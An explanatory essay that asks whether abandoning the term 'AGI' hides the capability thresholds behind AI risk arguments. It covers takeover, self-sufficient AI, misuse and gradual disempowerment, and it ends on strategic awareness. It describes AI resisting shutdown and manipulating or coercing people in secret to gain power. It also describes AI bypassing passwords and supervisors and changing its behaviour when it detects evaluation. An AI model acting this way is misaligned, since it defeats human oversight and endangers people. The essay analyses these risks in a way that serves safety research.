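# Does dropping the term "AGI" hide the capability thresholds that AI risk arguments rely on?

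## What "AGI" has meant and why people want to drop it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build it. They and their critics disagree about which tasks count, which people set the standard, and how much a system must do on its own. Since 2025, company leaders, academic researchers, critics of the industry and some people who work on AI safety have all argued against using the term. Their arguments have prompted a worry that people may lose sight of capability thresholds if they describe progress only as a rising score or a growing list of tasks. Capability thresholds are levels of an ability beyond which new outcomes become possible or existing safeguards fail, and some accounts of how AI could become dangerous depend on them.

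### What the word was for

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology. He meant systems that rival the human brain and can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation. Hardly anyone adopted the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Shane Legg co-wrote, reports that Legg came up with the same phrase in 2001 without having heard of Gubrud. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it for a book by the computer scientists Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel had considered calling the book's subject "real AI" or "strong AI", according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

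They wanted a term that contrasted with the "narrow" AI programs of the time, each of which did only one job, such as recognising zip codes, catching card fraud or filtering spam. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in a 2026 essay that a loose term was good enough for this because every existing system was so far from general that the details of the definition hardly mattered. The book's definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and an ability to solve varied problems in varied settings. As Kahn remarks, that left open what degree was reasonable and which problems counted.

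The term then spread from this small circle to companies. Legg put it on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010, and OpenAI's founders made building AGI their mission in 2015. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which changed the test from cognitive ability to economic performance.

### Five definitions and what each would count today

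Whether a machine counts as AGI depends on which of the current definitions is used. Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, gave his definition in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, covers the levels Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, bases his definition on learning.

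| Definition | What a system must do | Would today's systems count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Outperform people, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Contested, since nobody has settled the list of work |
| Google DeepMind's levels (2023) | Reach one of five levels, from matching unskilled people to beating every skilled one | Yes, at the lowest level, from ChatGPT onwards |
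| Google DeepMind's faculties (2026) | Match the median adult or better on each of ten cognitive faculties | Undecided; in March 2026 several faculties lacked good tests |
| Hassabis (2026) | Show every cognitive capability that humans have | No; in January 2026 he put it five to ten years away |
| Chollet | Efficiently acquire skills outside its training data | Contested; it depends on how much data and computation the learning may cost |

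OpenAI's wording is hard to apply, though it looks the most practical of these. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, points out that the work people pay for depends on the technology they already have. Monks once copied manuscripts for a living, and people once worked as typesetters and spellcheckers. Taken literally, the economic definition means that humanity has already reached AGI several times. Freezing the list of tasks at a certain date would leave the word meaning something else a year later, and including every task that people will ever value would make the test impossible to run.

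Burnell and colleagues take more care over measurement. They propose giving an AI system and a representative sample of adults with secondary schooling the same unpublished tasks, then recording what share of the people the system beats on each of ten faculties. These include perception, memory, reasoning, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking). The paper describes what different profiles would suggest about a system, but Kahn is the one who interprets the human median on all ten as the bar for AGI.

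Hassabis measures AGI against the best humans. He asks for a system that could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did, or found a new genre of art. He also requires physical skill. Kantrowitz suggested that such a machine would already be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in nearly all domains. Hassabis rejected the label, arguing that individual humans have done these things.

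In Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, the test-taker must work out a hidden rule from a few examples in coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that a new model had scored 87.5%, above the pass mark of 85%, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. The score settled little, and in March 2026 Chollet and his collaborators released a third edition, in which the system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out its own goals.

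In September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, researchers still disagreed about whether it had. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet first.

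### Jaggedness

These disagreements mattered less when people expected AI to improve evenly. Toner observes that if AI had progressed from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI performs above human level at some tasks and below it at others, including tasks that look alike. This pattern is called jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. The experimenters called this a "jagged technological frontier".

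Particular missing abilities may be part of the explanation. People compensate for their weak spots, as when a student who gets a D at midterm studies harder. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a chess endgame on which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seemed to lack this kind of self-monitoring even though it had tools and feedback. The paper acknowledges that a later model may well fix that case, but its more lasting point is that people's intuitions about how skill carries over between tasks come from experience with other people and mislead them about machines.

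Because AI systems' abilities are uneven, they meet different definitions of AGI at different times. They meet a definition that requires only breadth, at any level of skill, early. They meet one that requires doing most paid work later, once most of their abilities have improved. They meet one that requires every human faculty only when their weakest ability is good enough. An average score makes this unevenness hard to see. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues scored GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, at 57% of the way to a well-educated adult, but that figure alone doesn't show which abilities fall short.

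### Who wants to drop the word, and why

Altman has been the most persistent critic of the term among company leaders. In January 2025 he preferred OpenAI's own five levels of capability to the question "is it AGI, or is it not AGI". AI Magazine (2025) reports that later that year he told a business audience that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", since even the same person will define it differently at different times. In August he called it "not a super useful term". By the end of the year he wished everybody would agree that they had "whooshed by" AGI and were on the way to superintelligence. When Kantrowitz put this to Hassabis, he answered that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain".

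Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dislikes the term "AGI" and writes "powerful AI" instead. Over a few months in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta switched from "general intelligence" to "personal superintelligence". Two other executives still use "AGI" but have changed the test for it. METR credits Satya Nadella of Microsoft with the idea that AGI should show up as 10% economic growth. In March 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AGI had been achieved, but he was using a podcast host's definition, based on whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion. In the same conversation, he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

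Conceptual concerns probably don't fully explain the retreat from the term. Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (2025) links it to the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that August and to expectations inflated by talk of AGI. A year later the mood had changed again, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Google's leaders were signalling that AGI was within reach.

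Academic researchers complain instead that the word gives their field a bad target. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, where people who share a word assume that they share a goal. Another is "generality debt", where developers rely on a tool's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. The other four concern weak science, hidden value judgements, goals that win out through luck or incentives, and the exclusion of other disciplines and communities. The paper calls for many specific goals instead of one, and for more people to be involved in choosing them.

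In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to the "general" in AGI. They argue that humans are specialists in what evolution needed from them and cannot see their own blind spots. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer program beats him. Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This reply seems fair, but it does not apply to anyone who uses "general" to mean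 "about as broad as a person", as most of the definitions above do. Their proposed substitute, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", would judge AI by how fast it learns new tasks that matter, which is a rate with no particular threshold.

Critics of AI hype think the word serves political purposes. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call it a vague signifier that lets technology executives collect capital and public money while avoiding accountability. They argue that promises of AGI helped motivate the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, makes nearly the opposite accusation. He told Goldman that Altman was disowning the word to escape regulation, and compared him to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Both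 charges could be true of different companies or different years. Together they suggest that whether a company uses or avoids the word does little to keep it accountable.

### Toner's alternative

Toner comes from AI safety and takes the coming transition to very advanced AI seriously, but she thinks "AGI" now gets in the way of thinking about it. She calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" of many related points. She doesn't object to fuzziness alone, since love and justice are fuzzy too. People could use the term and be understood when AGI was still distant. But today's best systems exceed some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the word is no longer enough to make a speaker's meaning clear. One speaker may mean a chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third a machine that works exactly like the brain, consciousness included. Toner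 would have retired the word in 2022, when ChatGPT proved to be clearly general but below human level in most respects.

In her experience people use the word for two purposes. Some want to predict a phase change: after AGI, things will work differently. Others want only to say that AI still has a long way to rise. For a phase change she recommends naming the milestone that would bring it about and saying why, and she offers four candidates:

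- fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, a runaway in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement;
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could lead to massive and irrecoverable job loss;
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore dispense with them;
- AI that is conscious or otherwise worthy of moral status, which should change how people treat it.

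The essay mentions each consequence only in parentheses, so it proposes vocabulary but leaves others to argue for each milestone.

For the other purpose, she suggests plain description, such as "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or the word "superintelligence". She admits that "superintelligence" is also vague, but thinks what it refers to is still distant enough for the term to be useful. That may be optimistic, since an article reposted by Digitpatrox found that people in the industry were already blurring superintelligence with AGI in 2025. Toner also cites AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's point that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" lose people's attention and are interpreted in very different ways. Toner therefore advises anyone who expects radical change to describe it vividly. Her examples are the death of all humans, civilisation's energy output growing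 tenfold every year, and probes leaving for other stars at near light speed.

### The worry as an argument

The worry about dropping the word becomes easier to test when its steps are separate.

1. Some arguments about AI risk turn on particular capabilities whose arrival changes what can go wrong.
2. The word "AGI" keeps those capabilities in view.
3. The descriptions that replace it leave them out.

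If all three hold, dropping "AGI" hides the capabilities that AI risk arguments rely on. Besides automated AI research and self-sufficiency, the usual example is strategic awareness. A system has strategic awareness if it models the world well enough to see how gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings would affect its ability to achieve its goals.

Altman's description of AI progress is the best evidence that replacements for "AGI" can leave out thresholds. In a speech that AI Magazine quotes, he said that the year in which one declares AGI or superintelligence matters far less than "one long, beautiful, shockingly smooth exponential", which has no point that marks when to stop and check.

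OpenAI's guiding documents also use the term less than they did. The 2018 charter used "AGI" twelve times and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. A typical condition was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which replaced the charter as the company's guide, uses the term twice and refers to society contending with "each successive level of AI capability". *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) notes that the promise to step aside is gone. Altman still expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and others to solve serious problems before going further, but he names no condition that would start one. Losing the promise as the term became rarer fits the worry that dropping "AGI" hides capability thresholds,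 but it does not show that one change caused the other. OpenAI had become a very large company facing fierce competition, which could also explain the loss, and it could have kept the promise by tying it to a more exact condition.

Critics of the term "AGI" argue that it misleads people about the capability thresholds it is supposed to mark. Togelius argues that it implies a single thing that arrives in a discrete event, with different rules applying before and after. He says people who hold such views should argue for them openly and "not smuggle them in via terminology". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think of AI as a normal technology, also deny that AGI is a milestone. METR lists dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and adds that all of them could emerge to lesser degrees from systems short of AGI. A regulator who waits for AGI would therefore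 respond to them late. On this view, policymakers coordinate better on specific triggers, which are stated conditions that oblige someone to act once they are met, because two governments can check whether a system has passed a given test far more easily than they can agree on whether it is generally intelligent.

Many safety writers, including Toner and Amodei, have already dropped the word. Others use "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. METR keeps "AGI" but redefines it as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warned Goldman against losing sight of the danger as talk of AGI faded, but he did not insist on the term: "whatever you call this, it's dangerous". Toner's list names thresholds more directly than "AGI" did, so the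 claim that replacements leave them out can be true of only some replacements, most clearly Altman's exponential.

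## Which AI risk arguments depend on a capability threshold

The worry about dropping "AGI" rests on the claim that some AI risk arguments depend on AI having particular capabilities. AI could reach such a capability threshold gradually, over many years, and the threshold could be imprecise. Whether AI has thresholds is a separate question from whether it will improve suddenly. The word "discontinuity" makes the two easy to confuse, and people who doubt that AI will improve suddenly sometimes conclude that it has no thresholds.

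### Three things called a discontinuity

"Discontinuity" can mean a jump in a measured score, in the rate of progress, or in consequences. A score jumps when one model gets 30% on a test and its successor gets 90%. Such a jump may matter a lot or hardly at all. If the questions are about equally hard, a modest improvement in ability can raise the score that much.

The rate of AI progress can jump even if capability scores rise continuously. The *AI 2027* team, which wrote a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, predicts that progress will stay continuous but speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. The prediction appears in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay the team wrote with two of its best-known critics.

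A jump in consequences happens outside the test, when something becomes possible in the world that was not possible a little earlier. Risk arguments need only this kind of jump, and a completely smooth change can cause it. Suppose a river rises ten centimetres a day behind a levee whose top is three metres above the water. The damage stays at zero for thirty days, and then the town floods. To predict the flood from the water level, a forecaster also needs to know the height of the levee. The river doesn't determine that height, and people can raise it.

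Altman's "shockingly smooth exponential" could therefore describe AI's scores accurately and still leave out every point at which the consequences change.

### Why a blurred edge does not remove the difference

Few thresholds are exact. Sceptics can fairly ask which model, on which day, would be the first one able to take power from people, and nobody will be able to say. But this does not show that there is no real difference between AI that could take power and AI that could not.

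This reasoning has the same form as the heap paradox, which assumes that one grain of sand is not a heap and that adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap. Applying that rule repeatedly implies that ten thousand grains are not a heap either. The conclusion is false, although philosophers still disagree about which step goes wrong. Whichever step it is, heaps differ from single grains even though no particular grain makes the difference.

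A blurred threshold creates a practical problem. While AI is in the blurred range, informed people will disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold, and anyone who waits for them to agree will act late. Laws often deal with this by drawing a line inside the range. For example, an exact age of adulthood is useful even though nobody thinks people mature overnight on their eighteenth birthday. The *AI 2027* team also expects a blurred threshold, and thinks AI may stop behaving like an ordinary technology somewhat before it matches top humans at everything, especially if it spends a long time being better than people at most jobs but not all of them.

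The heap paradox helps defend a capability threshold only if people have some other reason to believe the threshold exists. Anyone making an argument about AI risk still has to specify the outcome beyond the threshold and the ability that makes it possible. The main arguments differ on these points.

| Risk argument | What AI must be able to do | Does it need a capability threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
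| Takeover | Win power over people, or keep it, when they resist | Yes |
| Extinction by AI that survives it | Maintain and copy itself without any people | Yes, and the AI must also have the equipment |
| Misuse | Give expert-level help in one dangerous field | Yes, a separate one for each field |
| Gradual disempowerment | Compete with people in more and more roles | No single one |
| Accumulative risk | Cause many smaller harms that weaken society | No; the tipping point is in society |

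### Takeover

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the traditional picture of an AI catastrophe "decisive" because it involves an abrupt, large-scale event. She finds two ideas behind this picture. The first is that a system's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system may have a pointless or harmful goal. The second is that many goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding being switched off and acquiring resources. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips.

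Takeover arguments depend on a capability threshold, because they require AI that can win power against people who resist, or keep it when people try to take it back. A weak machine whose goal was to make paperclips would not meet this threshold, since people could unplug it. Bostrom stated the condition in 2002, when he wrote that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could destroy humanity, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so".

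This threshold need not coincide with AGI. Kasirzadeh notes that some versions of the argument, including Joseph Carlsmith's, allow for AI with extreme abilities in only a few areas. The threshold also depends on how much access people give AI systems and how well they defend against them. People disagree about what would count as a takeover, which makes it hard to forecast.

### Extinction and self-sufficient AI

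*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone that is easier to picture. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, or at least until it reached hard physical limits. The definition includes the systems' chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain everything.

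This would take abilities far beyond those of today's AI. The systems would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply, buildings and hardware just to keep running. At first they might make more copies by running themselves more efficiently on the same chips. Once they could gain no more efficiency, they would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Continued growth would also require new sources of energy and materials, protection against events such as geomagnetic storms, and scientific discoveries that humans had never made.

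An AI could have all the necessary skills and still not be self-sufficient, for example if people still maintained the power stations. Cotra considers this distinction an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. In her view, anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her about the future, whereas arguments over whether AGI has arrived are often about words.

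Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone mainly because of its direct connection to extinction. AI that killed everyone before it could manage without people would also destroy itself, so AI must be self-sufficient to cause human extinction and survive it. Extinction could still happen without self-sufficient AI if a person used AI to make a pathogen, or if a system was indifferent to its own survival. Takeover doesn't require self-sufficiency either. Cotra thinks AI could control the world while still relying on people for important physical work, and she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place.

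In January 2026 Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

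Lee's doubts mostly concern the physical world. He wrote about sidewalk delivery robots that seemed about to spread everywhere but hadn't six years later. Robots that can dance still struggle to pick things up without crushing them, and a robot that wears out an elbow motor every week would cost too much to maintain. He also thinks that much of the knowledge in chip factories isn't in any textbook, so if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the machines. Cotra replied that robots are probably limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, and that companies will profit from training AI on this kind of unwritten knowledge. She added that a very intelligent AI might invent a different technology, perhaps tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves.

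The two forecasts differ by decades, but they concern the same event. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots would make him think self-sufficiency was closer. Cotra said she would move her estimate later if general-purpose robotics stagnated.

Cotra also expects an ambiguous period around the threshold. AI would do most of the research and robots would be common, but people would still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody would be sure how irreplaceable they were. To track the transition, she would like to measure how many humans a given AI population needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today.

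The number of people an AI needs could fall smoothly and still have an abrupt effect. An AI that needs ten million people needs something like a functioning society. Cotra points out that if it needed only a thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Lee doubts that the number would fall that far before robots could do everything, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are spread all over the world and somebody has to be there to do the last 1% of the work.

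### Misuse

AI needs much less ability to contribute to a catastrophe when a person intends the harm. It only has to provide skill that the person lacks in a single field, such as virology or hacking. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that AI would only have to lower the skill someone needs to design and make an engineered pathogen, without acting on its own. Even a specialised system might do this. Kasirzadeh cites 2022 research in which a pharmaceutical company investigated whether AI tools for drug discovery could help create toxic substances similar to the nerve agent VX.

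The danger may grow unevenly even if the AI improves steadily. Making a weapon takes several stages, and failure at any one of them can stop the attempt. An AI that helps with all but one stage may therefore add little danger, but many more people could make the weapon once it also helps with the remaining stage. Developers set thresholds of this kind in their safety rules, separately for each field.

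Defences affect the threshold as well. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more. They would rather make society more resilient than try to keep the ability out of everyone's hands. This approach is sensible, but it still requires people to know how fast AI capabilities are improving.

### Two catastrophes without a threshold

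Two papers argue that AI could ruin humanity's future without crossing any capability threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people. Labour has received about 60% of US economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. States depend on their citizens for taxes, work and military service, so even autocrats need some popular support.

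If AI gradually took over this work, people would lose that leverage. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would fall behind competitors that left decisions to AI. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. People might stay rich for a while as their influence shrank. In a worse version, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many people struggled to meet basic needs. None of this requires a sudden gain in ability or AI systems that conspire to seize power.

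The argument requires AI to become very capable eventually. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence to machines that outcompete them in almost all roles in society, and several definitions of AGI describe a similar level of capability. But the argument doesn't require a sudden change when AI reaches that level, because people would have been losing influence for years as AI gradually took over jobs and decisions.

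Some consequences could still be abrupt. In the paper's simplified model, inspired by earlier work in economics, the share of tasks that AI cannot do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone judging how workers were doing by their wages would be reassured until the collapse began.

Kasirzadeh's alternative to decisive catastrophe is accumulative risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the 2040 she imagines, personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, and hackers have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop pathogens, surveillance is everywhere, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone. Each problem makes society less able to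 absorb the next, and eventually a modest shock spreads from system to system.

Kasirzadeh compares the final stage to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. The consequences do jump suddenly, but when they jump depends on how fragile society has become, and the AI might be no more capable on the day of the collapse than it was a year earlier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Tests for dangerous abilities in individual models would do little to detect a gradual loss of control.

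Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both papers include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would resist, and that scenarios without serious conflict are unlikely to unfold as described. This is a little harsh on Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. If he is right, the slow scenarios are less likely, but they still do not depend on a capability threshold.

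Jedlička also suggests that society could change abruptly because people expect AI to reach a threshold, much as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The change would then come before the ability people feared, and could come even if AI never gained that ability.

### The objection that AGI is not a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point in AI development. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and the bomb immediately changed the war and world politics. They think AGI would be unobservable, because no level of capability has special significance, and would have no immediate impact.

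Their example is an imaginary successor to o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. It has the same design but always finds the right web page, and it can download and run any code it needs. It would play chess at a superhuman level by downloading a chess program, and it would arguably meet some definitions of AGI. But it could not learn new skills from experience unless its developers retrained it, and it would probably fail at many tasks in the real world. If a company announced that such a system was AGI, businesses and governments would have no new reason to act.

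This is a good argument against treating AGI as a threshold, but a weaker one against thresholds defined by an outcome. If an AI population could keep its own power stations running after every human had died, it would by definition have overcome the practical obstacles that defeat the imaginary chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI will change the economy slowly. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments had to write new rules. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. If AI spreads in the same way, it will not cause sudden mass unemployment at any level of capability.

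This argument doesn't cover misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in 2026, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. It also doesn't settle how quickly AI companies will automate their own work, which matters most for Cotra's forecast. oliviahelens argues that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about the technology they are adopting, and that a transformation can be slow and still unlike any before it.

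Narayanan and Kapoor's most important argument about takeover is that capability is not power. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. They find both in Amodei's description of "powerful AI", where proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions are powers, which a system has only if people let it. They believe that people can keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to do so, and they want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

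Narayanan and Kapoor do make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that then do the same. They doubt that this would lead to unlimited speedups, because some abilities may require slow interaction with the real world, computing power is limited, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they admit that they could be wrong, and that there could then be "some discontinuities in impact", so they call for early warning systems. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture recursive self-improvement, since either could come long before the other.

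An early warning system makes sense only if some level of ability matters more than the levels below it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that at least one capability threshold may exist, though they reject the name AGI for it. Anthropic, which is trying to automate AI research, also considers that threshold important. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

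In the joint Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the *AI 2027* team that "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. They do not expect this to happen, because they think building it would require a long process of real-world feedback.

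### Power that nobody meant to grant

Capable AI need not be powerful, but this protects people only as long as they decide how much power it has, and they could lose that choice gradually. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies that each hand over a few more decisions to keep up with their rivals, until AI has a degree of influence that nobody chose to give it. oliviahelens thinks people are already granting access too freely. She points out that the US armed forces use AI widely, that the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted access to its model for all lawful purposes, and that many people let AI answer their email. People chose to grant access in all of these cases, so none of them shows AI taking power, but they are evidence against the expectation that systems will have to prove themselves thoroughly in less critical settings first.

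AI might also acquire power directly. Cotra suggests that misaligned systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure they need, perhaps in secret. Passwords, supervisors and legal contracts limit an AI only if it cannot get around them, so an AI above some level of ability could gain power by bypassing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this conclusion. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), calls AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". The essay presents its view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. The recommendation could be right even if the prediction is wrong. In the Asterisk essay, they and the *AI 2027* team agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.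 The two groups disagree about whether people could still withhold that power from a far more capable system.

The worry's first premise, that some risk arguments depend on particular capabilities, is true. Arguments about takeover, misuse and extinction by self-sufficient AI depend on capability thresholds, while those about gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk do not. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that, for most of these thresholds, testing a model in a laboratory cannot settle whether AI has crossed them. Self-sufficiency depends on robots and power stations, misuse on society's defences, and takeover on what access AI has or can obtain. AI may also cross the thresholds many years apart. A specialised system could give dangerous help with a weapon long before anyone would call it AGI, and AI could meet most definitions of AGI while still needing millions of people to keep it running.

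## Strategic awareness as a threshold

Laboratory tests have another weakness when the threshold is strategic awareness, because a system that understands how power would serve its aims may also understand what its developer will do with the test results, and adjust its behavior during the test.

### Carlsmith's definition and argument

The usual definition of strategic awareness comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith focuses on AI systems with three properties. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.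 It has strategic awareness if those models are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

By Carlsmith's rough test, a system is strategically aware if it can work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and if it makes its plans using the same models it uses to work this out. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, makes plans, but its model covers only the Go board. A language model may have absorbed everything people have written about power and off-switches and still lack strategic awareness, if it only writes about them when asked and doesn't use that knowledge to make and pursue plans of its own.

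The three properties are the starting point of an argument with six premises. Each premise is about what will happen by 2070 and assumes the earlier ones.

1. People will be able to build systems with all three properties, and to afford them.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
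4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that people could build such systems by 2070 at 65%, and the chance of the catastrophe at about 5%. He called the 5% estimate highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

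Strategic awareness is the reason to expect an AI to seek power at all, because a planner that has it can see that power would help achieve its objective, whatever that is. An AI without it can still do a lot of damage, as a crashing plane or a leaking reactor can. But Carlsmith thinks people could usually notice and contain the damage, because the system would not be trying to stop them.

He doesn't assume that developers will build such systems. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require strategic awareness, and an economy could rely mostly on specialised tools. But strategic awareness would help in running a company or managing a long experiment, and training a model on complicated tasks might produce it even if developers didn't intend it.

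### Three other things people call awareness

Situational awareness is knowledge of oneself and one's circumstances. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats it as a precondition in its version of Carlsmith's argument, and describes a situationally aware system as one that knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. A system could know both facts without understanding what extra computing power would do for it. It is harder to imagine a system that plans to keep power over people but doesn't know what it is or who controls it.

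Evaluation awareness is narrower, and concerns whether a system recognises that it is being tested. Some researchers require only recognition, while the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also requires the model to change its behaviour as a result. The distinction matters because a model might notice a test and give the same answers anyway.

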